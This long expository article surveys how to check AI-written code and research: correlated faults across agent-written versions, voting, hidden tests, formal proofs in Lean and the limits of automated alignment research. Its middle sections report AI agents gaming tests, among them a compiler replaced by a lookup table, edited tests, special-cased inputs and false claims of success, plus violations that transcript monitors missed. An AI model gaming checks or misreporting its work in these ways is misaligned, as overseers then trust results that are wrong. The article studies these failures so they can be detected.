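Most of the faulty versions mishandled two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, if the permitted radius is 5, the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 1) fit, because a circle of radius 4 around (4, 0) contains all three. The circle through all three has a radius of 8.5, so a program with this fault reports that they don't fit.

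The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs because of this fault, so nearly all of the 429 shared failures come from one misunderstanding of geometry. The total mainly reflects how often the random inputs included triangles that trigger the fault, and is a poor measure of how many different mistakes the agents had in common.

Ron and colleagues trace the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions are hard but clear enough. Two other conditions, which involve angles close to 180 degrees, are ambiguous because a program can compare either the angle inside the corner or the one outside it. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes give different answers at limited precision. The oracle uses one comparison and some versions written with Gemini 3.1 Pro use the other, so these versions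 count as wrong for a choice the specification left open.

Changing the language hardly helped. Among pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent program helped slightly at best. Of the faulty pairs from different programs, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 from the same program. The exception was Codex, whose 11 admitted versions never failed. Including one of them would have exposed the circle fault because it was correct, but nobody could have known that beforehand without an oracle.

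### What a majority vote gains

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three from the 48 versions, 17,296 in all, and let each group vote. Mean failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group. In total, 11,844 groups (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The worst group failed 419 times, and the worst single version failed 10,469 times.

Almost all of this gain comes from outvoting mistakes that only one version made. The circle fault is in 18 versions, and any two of them in a group can outvote the third version. 5,406 groups contain two or three of the 18. One other pair of versions shares ten failures, which makes another 46 groups fail. These are all of the 5,452 groups that failed at least once. A single version failed 387 times on average, and the circle fault caused 157 of those failures. Voting reduced the 157 only to 131, but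 it removed nearly all of the other 230.

In general, if a share q of all versions has the same fault, a majority of three randomly chosen versions has it with a probability of about

3q² − 2q³

When q, the share of versions with the fault, is 10%, the majority in a three-version vote has the fault 2.8% of the time, a large improvement. For the circle fault, where q is 37.5%, the figure is about 32%. When q is 60%, it is 65%, so voting makes the fault more likely.

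Voting had helped the students' programs more. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that their failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for groups of three. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001. In both experiments, voting reduced failures, but by far less than the theory predicted.

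### Twelve models and 224 problems

One specification with one tricky piece of geometry is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues published a much broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in July 2026. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, using five languages and three prompt styles, and collected five solutions for each combination. They discarded the 40.8% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests and had groups of the remaining solutions vote.

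A group counts as reliable on a problem if its majority output passes every test. The researchers measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability of the group − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

A score of 0 means that voting added nothing, and 1 means that it added as much as independent failures would allow.

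| Groups of | Reliability | Effectiveness, all groups | Effectiveness, one model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

If failures had been independent, the groups of five would have reached a reliability of about 0.95. For groups of three, using different models instead of one raised effectiveness from 0.27 to 0.44. Mixing languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts from 0.41 to 0.44. Asking one model for three versions takes the least work but gives up most of the benefit.

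The choice of models also matters. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.59 in groups of three. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97 for reliability, slightly below the 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone. Someone who only needs the best possible program may therefore do better to use one version from the strongest model.

Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty solutions to 15 of the problems. Programs that failed on different inputs often had the same fault. On one problem about connected regions in a grid, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most of these solutions relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignored how its cells were arranged. On another problem, many solutions calculated a result step by step when a direct formula existed, so they ran out of time on the same large inputs.

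The independence baseline treats all tests of a given kind as equally hard, so some of the shortfall must come from tests that are hard for every model. This matters for explaining the failures, but it doesn't change how often the vote is wrong. The twelve models also did not include the largest available at the time. Stronger models might make fewer shared mistakes, or they might make only the ones that are hardest to avoid.

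### Checking needs less independence than voting

Critics of the 1986 experiment objected that two versions can fail on the same input in different ways. If three versions give three different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and at least doesn't pass on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no output when the aircraft needs one has still failed.

Unlike an aircraft's control system, a researcher checking an experiment has time to investigate when two implementations disagree, and the disagreement shows where to look. The check fails only if all the versions give the same wrong answer. With three versions, one correct program is enough to expose a mistake that the other two share, whereas a majority vote would accept the mistake.

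The averages below show how much difference this makes for the 48 agent-written versions. They are calculated from the published failure counts, assuming that versions that failed on the same input gave the same wrong output.

| Procedure | Wrong outputs accepted per million | Disagreements per million |
|---|---|---|
| Use one version | 387 | – |
| Take the majority of three | 131 | – |
| Compare two and investigate disagreements | 57 | About 660 |
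| Compare three and investigate disagreements | 20 | About 990 |

Comparing two versions and having a person investigate disagreements lets through fewer than half as many wrong outputs as running three versions and taking a vote. The person would not have to study all 660 disagreements, because fixing one fault can remove hundreds of them, as in Regehr's compiler tests. But the 57 wrong outputs that remain are far more than the 0.1 per million expected if the versions failed independently.

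These figures describe single outputs. Agreement is weaker evidence that a whole program is correct. Of the 1,128 possible pairs, 351 consist of two versions that never failed, and another 121 consist of versions that failed on exactly the same inputs. All 472 pairs would agree on every one of the million inputs, but in about 26% of them both versions are faulty. A million tests without a disagreement therefore lower the chance that a version is faulty only from 44%, the share of all versions that contained a fault, to about 26%.

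### When comparison never finds the fault

More test inputs help only if the shared fault is not completely shared. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, includes a model of this by Susan Brilliant and Knight. Let p be the probability that a fault causes a failure on a random input, and r the share of those failures in which the other version gives the same wrong output. A perfect oracle finds the fault after 1/p tests on average. A comparison of two versions needs at most

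1 / ((1 − r) × p)

tests on average. If half of the failures are hidden, the comparison takes at most twice as long as the oracle. If 98% are hidden, it may take 50 times as long, which is still affordable when tests cost almost nothing. If r is exactly 1 in both versions, no number of tests will find the fault.

The students' programs were well suited to finding faults by comparing outputs. Of the programs that omitted the 180-degree case, one failed on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs. The two would disagree on the other 194, which would reveal the fault in the first program. Once that was corrected, the 37 would reveal the fault in the second. Brilliant and Knight report that faults with identical failures were very rare in the 1986 programs.

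Of the 210 pairs of agents' programs in which both versions had a fault, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. The agents made fewer mistakes than the students, but comparing their programs would have been less likely to reveal those mistakes. This result rests largely on one fault in one specification, so it may not hold for other programs. It is still a reason to check how similar the versions are before relying on a long run without disagreements.

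### Estimating the value of agreement

A short calculation turns these observations into an estimate. Let both versions be wrong with probability p, let ρ be the correlation between their errors, and let s be the share of joint errors in which the wrong answers match. Then

P(both wrong) = b = p² + ρp(1 − p)

P(wrong, given that they agree) = sb / (1 − 2p + b + sb)

The numerator is the probability that both give the same wrong answer. The denominator adds the probability that both are right, which is 1 − 2p + b. The share of one version's errors that the comparison misses is sb/p, or roughly s × ρ when errors are rare and clearly correlated. For p = 1%:

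| Correlation ρ | Matching share s | Errors missed | Agreed outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 41% | 0.41% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for at least some tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information as k correlated ones is

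k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which for nine models comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth no more than about 2.6 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, so errors in code may be less correlated, but the example shows how little a unanimous verdict can mean.

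The matching share s is easier to influence. If the output is a single yes or no, two wrong answers always match. If each program prints its prediction for every test example, two different bugs are unlikely to produce the same list. In the earlier example where 30% of research results are wrong, a correlation of 0.4 and yes-or-no outputs would leave 23% of the agreed results wrong. This falls to 7% if only a quarter of joint errors match. Detailed outputs don't help when both programs are based on the same misconception, as with the circles.

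Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) measured the value of agreement directly in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They had 16 models write ten programs for each of several hundred short Python tasks and compared the outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. If a task has one right answer, at least one program must be wrong whenever two disagree, so the probability of a disagreement is at most twice the probability that a program is wrong.

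The programs disagreed on about two thirds of the tasks where at least one was wrong. On tasks where all the programs agreed, the average error rate was still 19% in one collection and 5% in the other, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. The same model wrote all ten programs for each task, which probably made shared mistakes more common.

With GPT-4o, writing two programs for each of 426 tasks cost $1.76 in total and exposed 40% of the faulty tasks. Ten programs per task cost $8.81, about two cents per task, and exposed 72%. Fifty cost $44 and exposed 81%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few versions. These programs were tiny functions. A second version of a real experiment costs far more, but the same diminishing returns would apply.

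Using a different model for the second version is the obvious improvement, but it is less clear which model to choose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture tend to give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. It also found that accurate models shared more errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that strong models shared fewer errors in their code. In a small comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude models on hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that the models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, so confidence did not identify those errors either.

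A different model still reads the same specification. According to Shape of Code, there is no known published study that measures how many common mistakes come from sharing a specification. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that avoided the problem by having engineers write two specifications and compare them before anyone wrote the program. In a small experiment, two researchers could each write a one-page description of the same question and give it to a different agent. This takes more human time than producing a second program, but it is the only one of these measures that could expose a wrong assumption in the description.

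## Human-written tests as the specification: SpecBench and maintainer reviews

When separately written programs share a wrong assumption, a researcher who knows what the programs should do may still catch it with tests. The researcher writes the tests once, then accepts any code that passes without reading it. In the earlier cost formula, the hours spent on the tests are the fixed term F, each run adds almost nothing, and no result goes to full review. Whether this approach is worthwhile depends on how often code that passes is wrong.

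### Examples, properties and formal statements

An **example test** gives one input and the output it should produce. In the sycophancy study described earlier, a program divides 1,000 labelled replies into 800 for training and 200 for testing. An example test could require it to return one list of 800 and one of 200. A faulty program that fills 50 places in the test list with copies of training replies would still pass.

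METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, reprints a real set of 26 example tests for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. One test checks that a family emoji, which computers store as several characters, comes out whole.

A **property test** states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool checks the rule on many generated inputs. For the split, the rule could be that every reply appears in exactly one of the two lists. This test catches the 50 copied replies without anyone having to work out a correct split by hand. It can still miss rare faults. A thousand random datasets will almost certainly expose a fault that affects 1% of datasets, but they have about a 99% chance of missing one that affects 1 in 100,000.

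A **formal statement** expresses the rule in a mathematical language, so that a proof can cover every input:

for every list of replies with different ID numbers, and every random seed, train ∩ test = ∅ and train ∪ test = all replies

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a proof that the program obeys this rule. But a program that puts all 1,000 replies in the training list and none in the test list also obeys it, so the researcher has to specify the sizes of the lists. Even then, if the dataset contains the same text under two ID numbers, one copy can end up in each list, and test data would leak into the training even though the proof is valid.

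### Near-perfect scores on the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how much a pass means when an agent can see the tests it has to pass. The benchmark's 30 programming tasks range in size from a parser for a common data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference implementation, to an operating-system kernel with 110,000.

The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which check one feature at a time. A further 93 tests, on average, are held out and use the features together. In the database task, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test does all of this in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the reference implementation passes both sets of tests. The benchmark's main measure is

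gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The researchers tested Codex, Claude Code and an open-source agent program with several other models, in about 2,000 runs that cost under $20 each on average. All the models scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely, so the visible scores alone could not distinguish good programs from bad ones. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two scores, depending on the method for choosing which version of the code to improve next.

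Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference implementation. The paper's abstract gives 28 points for "the gap" without specifying a statistic. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so code length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Many experiments need only a few thousand lines of code, which puts them closer to the range where the worst gap was smaller.

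The most blatant case came from the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, Carlini's reference compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search method discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

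### Cheating or unfinished work

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Codex's genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| An agent's SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Most of the gap is probably ordinary incompleteness, although Zhao and colleagues call it a measure of reward hacking. The lookup table is clearly cheating, but the database isn't. Its agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the grouping code cannot find a column that the joining code has produced. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate, and when they classified the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A half-finished program passes more easy tests than hard ones whoever wrote it, and the study has no human programmers for comparison. A small gap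 also doesn't show that a program is good, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

Claude's C compiler, which Regehr tested with random programs, is the clearest evidence. The agents that wrote it never saw SpecBench's tests, so they cannot have gamed them. The held-out set includes 61 invalid programs that a compiler should reject, and the published rates imply that Claude's compiler accepted more than 40 of them. For example, it compiled programs that define the same variable twice or pass three values to a function that takes two. The test suite that guided its development checks only that valid programs run correctly. Regehr's random generators also produce only valid programs, so testing with more of those programs would not have exposed this fault.

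Stronger models also had smaller gaps, which fits the view that the gap mostly reflects unfinished work. Zhao and colleagues then added tests of combined features to the visible set. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, and 9 points is about one failure among the task's 11 held-out tests. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Apparently the agents on the SQL task had only lacked tests showing them that combined features failed, while on many of the other tasks they lacked the skill to fix the failures.

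Someone who accepts code without reading it can wrongly accept a program that passes the visible tests by cheating, or one that passes them but is unfinished. Held-out tests expose both. In an alignment experiment, a useful held-out test would run the data loading, one training step and the metric together on a tiny dataset for which the researcher has calculated the correct score by hand.

An earlier version of the study used a task closer to AI research, in which agents sped up GPU kernels, the short programs that do the heavy arithmetic in training. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of a whole training run. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel became faster but the training did not. These cases are not necessarily all cheating. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which measurement noise can easily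 hide. Either way, the visible score would have misled a researcher who wanted faster training.

### What maintainers reject

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. It scores an agent's patch, or proposed change to the code, with tests that developers wrote when they fixed the problem. In March 2026 METR published a comparison of these scores with the judgement of four maintainers, people who look after such projects. They reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

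Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. METR therefore included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which patches came from people. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so they would presumably turn down about a third of equally good work by an AI. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

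After this adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Without the human patches as a control, the estimate would have been higher, because some rejections caused by the maintainers' strictness would have looked like failures of the models.

The control group has only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for such patches could be from about 54% to 80%, and the adjusted score in the example could be between 43% and 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers also rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that many of their objections to these patches were about details.

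The 31 patches that had failed the tests served as a check on whether the tests reject valid patches. They covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. So these tests seldom reject valid patches, and their main weakness is false passes.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they broke other parts of the project or failed to solve the problem, but rejected others only because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A researcher who needs one correct number from a script can tolerate bad style. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and newer models may do better.

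METR's August 2025 study estimated how much work remains after an agent's code passes the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts and found none that a project could merge as it stood. They estimated that those that had passed the tests needed 26 minutes of repair on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on a task. At that rate, using the agent makes the work at most three times as fast, not counting the agent's own time. The estimate is rough, since it rests on four passing attempts, one of which lacked part of the main function, and the model is now long out of date.

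### Tests that contradict the task

SpecBench can't separate cheating from unfinished work, but *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) can, using another form of planted ground truth. It takes coding tasks from existing benchmarks and plants errors in the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. If the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, a changed test might require the function to classify 7 as not prime. The agent is told to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass shows that it violated its instructions.

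The researchers made two versions of each task, one that changes a single expected answer and another that keeps the correct test but adds a contradictory one, so no consistent function can pass both tests. A language model wrote the changes. For the 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they also confirmed that neither the original human solution nor an empty patch could pass.

In these October 2025 results, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of 103 shorter programming puzzles with one changed answer. Some agents edited the tests, despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case, or that counted calls to the function and returned a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once returned an object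 that compared as equal to any text.

More capable models generally cheated more here, but in SpecBench they had smaller gaps. The two results are compatible if SpecBench's gap mostly measures unfinished work, which becomes rarer as models improve.

Small changes to the set-up made a large difference:

- **Instructions.** On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under loose instructions and in 1% under the strictest ones. On the SWE-bench tasks, the strict wording only reduced the rate from 66% to 54%.
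- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them preserved the ordinary scores and stopped only the editing.
- **A way out.** When agents could flag a task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

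Having another model read the transcripts was less reliable. Claude monitors caught 86–89% of the violations on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the monitor missed a violation because the agent had described it as "backward compatibility".

These rates describe 2025 models on tasks where every honest attempt fails. They don't measure how often an agent cheats when the tests are sound, although a mistaken test in an ordinary project would create the same incentive. Researchers can easily reuse the method by adding one test that contradicts the task description and checking whether the agent reports the conflict or makes the test pass without mentioning it.

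### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

A lookup table can't satisfy a proof that covers every input. But a proof checker verifies only the formal statement, which may differ from the author's claim. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave it to the human. The many formal proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 include plenty of examples of this mismatch.

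The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The error does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement, but an error that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous because Lean can then accept a proof of it.

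*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) makes such an error on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version requires only that the sum minus the target equal 0 in Lean's natural-number arithmetic, which replaces negative results with 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, for example, 6 − 20 counts as 0. Six separate checks accepted the proof, although trying the number 20 was enough to expose the error.

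Mismatches also occur without any intent to mislead. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, the Xena Project counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that having Lean code meant the main theorem was verified would be wrong about one paper in about eight.

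The disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026 is similar. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean verified that one exists. OpenAI's six papers also state that there are infinitely many, but the Lean theorem doesn't cover that statement, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

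A Lean proof can establish the same theorem as a written proof without verifying the written argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. One lemma in the written proof controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. Lean verified the main theorem by a partly different route, so the theorem is not in doubt. But Lean did not verify the written argument, so a mathematician who wants to reuse the written lemma has to check it separately.

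In a small experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the corrected version even though the original proof was wrong. Similarly, an agent that rewrites an experiment until the tests pass can fix an error in the code but leave it in the report.

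The checker itself can also be wrong, though rarely. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. The refutation exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the false proof, which is a common-mode failure like those in the previous section. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

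### What a person still has to read

*The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, summarises four checks that the Xena Project recommends for any Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts it. When the website applied these checks to its own 26 Lean files, six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

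Software can answer every question except the first. With Lean's *Comparator*, a person keeps the theorem's statement in a short file, separate from the proof. According to the instructions reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the tool confirms that the submitted proof uses the same statement and definitions and only the listed axioms, then rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel. An agent therefore can't substitute an easier theorem, and the person doesn't have to read the proof.

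Checking a theorem's statement can take far less reading than checking its proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, while the statement takes about two lines of Lean. But a reader also has to check every definition that the statement uses, unless it comes from a library that people have already examined. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines outside the standard library. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. At 200 lines an hour, an expert would need 28 hours to read them, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have read them carefully.

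Some quick tests can direct this reading. A reader can try the statement on small cases, as with the number 20. Eigner and colleagues recommend changing one condition or constant and running the check again. If the proof still passes although the condition should matter, the proof never used it. A reader should also look for default values. In Lean, the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers is 0, so a definition can seem to work when the object it describes does not exist.

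Leaving the comparison to another AI is risky. In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the faithfulness checks. Bastounis and colleagues quote one Lean user who looked through a book with a reported success rate of 56% and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text.

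A person could read the whole formal statement of the split between training and test data in a minute. It is harder to notice that "different replies" means different ID numbers in the code but different texts in the paper. A proof checker cannot detect this mismatch, but someone who knows how the data was collected might see it at once.

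## Alignment questions with no known answer

In every case so far, somebody had a right answer to compare results with, even if it covered only part of the experiment. Much alignment research is meant to settle whether a new and more capable model is safe to release, and nobody has a right answer to that question.

### Why reviewers may miss the errors

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies how to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps assess its successor. The researchers argue that such an assessment could look convincing and still be badly wrong,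 even if no agent sabotages the work.

Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks don't, though people do some of them well, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example may be deciding how much an experiment on a small model with a planted fault reveals about a much more capable model. Researchers can't release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence like this.

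All four designs help with the well-defined parts of an experiment, but none of them seems able to replace this kind of judgement. Human judgement can still find problems, though. The reviewers of the persona paper had no known answer to check its central claim against, and they still noticed that the word count was circular.

Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers would notice 80 of them. If training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, 28 errors remain, and reviewers notice 8 of them. The work is much better, but reviewers now catch 29% of its errors instead of 80%.

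In this example, 20 errors get past review both before and after training. Bowkis and colleagues go further, saying that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than reviewed human research. This would require agents to make more unnoticed errors than people do. They give some reasons to expect this. Agents produce more work, which pressures reviewers to hurry, and they make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

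The evidence for this step is weaker than the reasoning behind it. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues accept that many serious errors like these are still fairly easy to catch.

Planted errors can partly address this step. The paper proposes that one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another looks for them with AI help. An error-seeding estimate from this exercise would be too optimistic if the natural errors, unlike the planted ones, had survived training against reviewers. Held-out tests also help, as long as nobody trains the agents on the results.

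Even sound papers can add up to a wrong assessment. Suppose a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the results reveal nothing. The probability of scheming is then

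0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%, which is some 50 times as high, although no paper contains a mistake in its data or code.

Independent implementations can expose some of the coding errors that papers share, but fewer if the models writing them tend to make the same mistakes. They don't test a theory that the papers share, because each reproduction of the ten results would rely on the same theory. Two researchers who describe the question separately might notice the shared assumption, but none of the four designs reliably finds an assumption that everybody makes.

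Science often recovers from shared mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't count on such correction, because a developer might discover an overconfident assessment only after releasing a dangerous model. The four designs can reveal some errors earlier, on models that are safe to experiment with, but they can't remove that risk.

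### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic because so much alignment research is experimental. Carlsmith groups research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

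Carlsmith counts many alignment studies, including the 2025 auditing game, as normal science. People have a good record of evaluating such work. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over most scientists because they can inspect everything inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed.

Other alignment work is conceptual. Any safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into a judgement of risk. Carlsmith proposes having AI systems run a great many experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. Two AIs could debate a question whose answer the researchers know, to see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer reaches it. Physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent string theory results with an AI that has never seen them. Researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether people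 find them with AI help. These experiments all use planted or withheld answers to test the reviewers instead of the research.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments very similar to Carlsmith's, and he agrees with them that mistakes in a safety case could do far more harm than mistakes in most other research. They disagree about how well success on questions with known answers predicts success on questions without them. Carlsmith would train an AI on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure whether this prediction is right, so trusting it requires either a much better theory of how training generalizes or a better way to judge answers to the hardest problems.

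Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. also disagree about what human review can achieve. Carlsmith's goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best people, and he is cautiously optimistic that reaching it requires no major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. Bowkis et al. doubt that the review methods that work for human research will work equally well for research done by AIs. Carlsmith partly concedes this, because people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but may not have it for an AI.

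Carlsmith's comparison with ordinary science seems fair for a single experiment. The institute's argument is strongest when someone has to combine many experiments into a judgment about a new model.

### Checking a deception probe

As an invented example, suppose an agent reports that it has built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect deception. The probe gives each token a score, w·a + b, where a is the activation at that token and w and b are learned in training. It averages the scores over a reply and flags the reply if the average exceeds a threshold. To test the probe, the agent told an open model to lie in 500 conversations and to be honest in others. It reports that the probe flags 95% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones.

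**Tests of the metric code** come first because they take the least work. One test could use 100 honest replies, of which 95 have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and five have five tokens each, all scoring 0.8. The threshold must be at least 0.8 to flag at most 1% of these replies. A faulty program might pool all 9,525 tokens and set the threshold at the lowest score that no more than 1% of them exceed. That threshold would be 0.1, because the high-scoring tokens make up only 0.3% of the pool, and it would flag 5% of the honest replies.

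*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found this kind of pooling in the released code for a well-known 2025 deception probe. With the threshold set by reply, as the original paper described, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate, down from 96%.

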